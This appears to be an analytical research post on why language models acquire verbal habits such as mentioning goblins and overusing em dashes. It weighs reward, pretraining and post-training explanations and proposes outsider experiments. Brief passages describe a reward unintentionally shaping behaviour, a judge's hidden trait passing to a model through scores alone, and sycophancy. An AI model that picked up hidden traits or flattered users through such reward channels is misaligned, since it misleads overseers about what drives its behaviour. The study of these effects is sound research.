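The fall in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 also doesn't show whether the reward caused the habit. If Nerdy's users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% whatever had caused the habit in training.

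The reward also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from, since reinforcement learning can only score words that the model already produces. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post based on the writer's own chats, dates the first "gremlin" to November 2024, with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to March 2025. The post points to Tumblr, where users call themselves "art goblins", and to the deals OpenAI reportedly made in 2024 to train on Tumblr and Reddit posts.

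One person's chat history can't show how common the words were, and Ace Linguist calls the link to these deals a guess. But the guess is compatible with OpenAI's account. Social media posts could have taught the model to use "goblin" in casual, playful writing, and the Nerdy reward could then have multiplied a rate already above zero.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the cause, so the company also suppressed the habit by instructing the model not to talk about goblins. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, this ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for Codex, which also restrict em dashes.

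### Where em dashes might come from

In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke favours older printed books as the source of the habit. GPT-3.5 hardly used em dashes, while GPT-4o used them about ten times as often. Between the two models, AI companies began looking for more high-quality text. Court filings show that Anthropic started scanning print books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. Many of those books could date from the 19th century, when dashes were more common. Goedecke calls the argument largely speculation.

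The published frequencies don't support a simple version of this explanation. Dashes peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5–2.75 in recent English. A model that matched the 1860 average would use only about 30–40% more dashes than people do now.

Individual novels have much higher rates. Figures in the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Em Dash* work out to 4.5 dashes per 1,000 words for *Oliver Twist*, 7.8 for *Moby-Dick* and 11.1 for *Jane Eyre*. But a model that learned its punctuation from such novels should also have picked up other features of their prose. Goedecke raises the same objection, asking why AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*.

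Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes that models' em dash habit comes from markdown, a plain-text notation that marks headings with "#" and list items with "-". Websites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow use markdown, and their text is common in training corpora. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash has no function in markdown, but argues that models learn from markdown to treat dashes in general as boundaries between units of text. In this account, when a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and lists but keeps the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training raises or lowers this tendency.

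A third possible cause is that raters like em dashes, perhaps because they sound conversational or educated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast host that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. This is the only evidence from inside a company, and it suggests a deliberate choice. But Altman didn't explain how the team did it, so we can't tell whether they used new SFT examples or changed the reward.

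A variant of this explanation attributes the habit to raters' regional English, as one explanation for "delve" does. Goedecke found only 0.22 em dashes per 1,000 words in a dataset of Nigerian English, less than a tenth of the general rate. If the dataset preserves dashes as people typed them, raters who followed Nigerian usage would have made em dashes rarer.

Goedecke also considers two explanations based on how models generate text. An em dash leaves many continuations open, and it can save tokens by replacing a connecting phrase. Both explanations should also apply to GPT-3.5, which didn't have the habit.

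### Freeburg's measurements

Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set without restrictions and another with instructions to write flowing prose and avoid markdown. That gave about 10,000 words per model and condition, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote only about 3,100. The human baseline was eight published essays totaling 57,232 words. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

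| Source | No restriction | No markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human essays | 3.23 | |

GPT-4o's rate is close to the mean for the human essays, and even GPT-4.1's is within their range of 0.33 to 17.12. If GPT-3.5 used a tenth as many dashes as GPT-4o, it used far fewer than people do, and much of the tenfold increase only brought the rate up to the human level. The timing also fits the medRxiv preprints, in which Czuma found little change before 2024.

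Freeburg also ran the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same computer. The base model produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the Instruct model produced none.

These results fit the view that post-training sets the rate. Only post-training can explain a real difference between the two Llama versions. The rate without restrictions fell by 87% between two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. A newer corpus could have contributed to the fall, but Altman's remarks suggest OpenAI was adjusting the rate on purpose.

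The Llama evidence is weak, however. A rate of 0.49 means four em dashes in 8,186 words, and a measure of dispersion would show whether all four came from one essay. If both versions had the same true rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time by chance. A real difference is more likely given the main test, where Instruct wrote about 20,000 words without an em dash.

### Why the markdown account remains unproven

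Freeburg takes the base model's four em dashes as confirmation that pretraining leaves a latent tendency to use them, but any model trained on English would produce some, with or without markdown in its corpus. The base model's rate of 0.49 is about 15% of the human mean, and even the upper end of the 95% interval, about 1.25, is well below that mean. In the only model family Freeburg could examine before post-training, the base model did not already overuse em dashes.

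The comparison between models gives the account some support. Across the twelve models, those that used more markdown also tended to use more em dashes, with a rank correlation of about 0.59. But raters who like well-structured answers could have encouraged both habits, and models from the same company are not independent cases. There are also clear exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-highest dash rate but used less than one markdown feature per 1,000 words.

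The account predicts that em dashes survive an instruction to avoid markdown. Ten models used em dashes, and in five of them the instruction cut em dash use by about 80% or more. Freeburg attributes survival to post-training that strengthened the tendency and disappearance to post-training that weakened it, so no result could count against the account. Freeburg recognizes this problem and suggests testing a model family trained on very little markdown.

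Freeburg also argues that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't persist under the instruction as em dashes do. If they did, the em dash's prestige might be enough to explain its persistence. But the study counted only em dashes and markdown features, so it has no measurements to support this argument.

The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's em dash rate by 14% in the main test and by 29% in a second test with the same two conditions. For DeepSeek V3, the reductions were 22% and 45%, so the tests give only an imprecise estimate of the instruction's effect. The second test also added a condition with a direct order not to use em dashes, and GPT-4.1 still wrote 3.86 per 1,000 words. Length also affects the rate, which reached 14.03 per 1,000 words when GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000-word essays without restrictions.

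The undisclosed training data is the harder obstacle. Freeburg assumes that all twelve models were trained on similar, markdown-heavy text, but nobody outside the companies can check how much markdown or how many old books each corpus contained. With an open corpus, researchers could count em dashes by publication date and in documents with and without markdown, then train small base models on versions of the corpus without the old books or without the markdown.

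### Repeating the goblin inquiry from outside

Shortly before OpenAI published its account, an outsider tested five GPT models for goblins and leaned towards the wrong explanation. The post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes the test, which used a few short prompts and ten answers per model. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned a goblin in one answer to an open question about fantasy and adventure, and the newer models never did. The author expected an effect of RLHF to appear in these tests, and so took the results as evidence against RLHF as the cause.

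The prompts were very unlikely to reveal the habit. They were literal questions, whereas the models used goblins in metaphors, and none were run with the Nerdy personality, where two thirds of the mentions occurred. The samples were also tiny, and zero mentions in ten answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

A better count would need about 9,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 175% increase that OpenAI measured. This assumes that one version mentions goblins in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the next in 2.75 of every 1,000. The prompts should invite metaphors and cover several personalities, and the researcher has to know which hidden instructions apply.

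The researcher also needs fixed model versions. Wu and colleagues point out that a company can replace a model without changing the name that software uses to request it. Xiaomi did this in September 2026, when it replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version that repeats itself less. A count that spans such a replacement would mix output from two models.

The later steps of the inquiry require training data or the ability to train a model:

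| Step | What OpenAI used | What an outsider could use |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the word is concentrated | ChatGPT traffic by personality | Matched prompts with different system prompts |
| Test whether a reward favours it | Scores from its own training | An open reward model and edited pairs of answers |
| Test whether it spreads | Samples taken during training | Checkpoints from a new training run |
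| Test whether it re-enters the data | GPT-5.5's SFT data | Open SFT data that includes model-written answers |

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trains a behaviour into small open models under one system prompt, then measures it under that prompt, under other prompts and with no system message. To study how a habit spreads, a researcher could use the same design with a Nerdy prompt and a reward for playful style, and count creature words in each condition.

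*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to remove one preference from a reward and leave the rest intact. In its experiments, a judge's trait could pass to a model through the judge's scores alone. The study scored every answer with two judges that differed in the trait and trained on

r = c + αs

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half their difference. With α = 1, this is the original judge's reward. With α = 0, only the part common to both judges remains, and the trait no longer passed to the model in either of the two settings tested. The part that carried it made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

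For goblins, one reward model could produce both scores by rating an answer that contains "goblin" and the same answer with a neutral word in its place. Setting α to 0 would give both versions the same reward, while playful answers would still get a higher reward. If "goblin" became more common anyway, extra reward for the word itself could not be the cause.

A change to the reward can also fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) altered the learning signal in DPO, which strengthened traits that the preference data represented clearly. It had little effect on general sycophancy, for which the data contained too little signal, and strengthening the intervention only reduced benchmark accuracy. A researcher should therefore check that creature words are common enough in the training answers before interpreting a null result.

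Separating the effect of the reward from that of the recycled examples requires four versions of the same training run: one with both, one with only the reward, one with only the SFT examples that contain creature words, and one with neither. Each version needs several random seeds. Running this comparison on an open model would be enough to show that the loop can turn a reward for playfulness into a habit of mentioning goblins. To show that it did so in GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have to run the comparison itself or give outsiders its starting checkpoint, reward model and SFT data.
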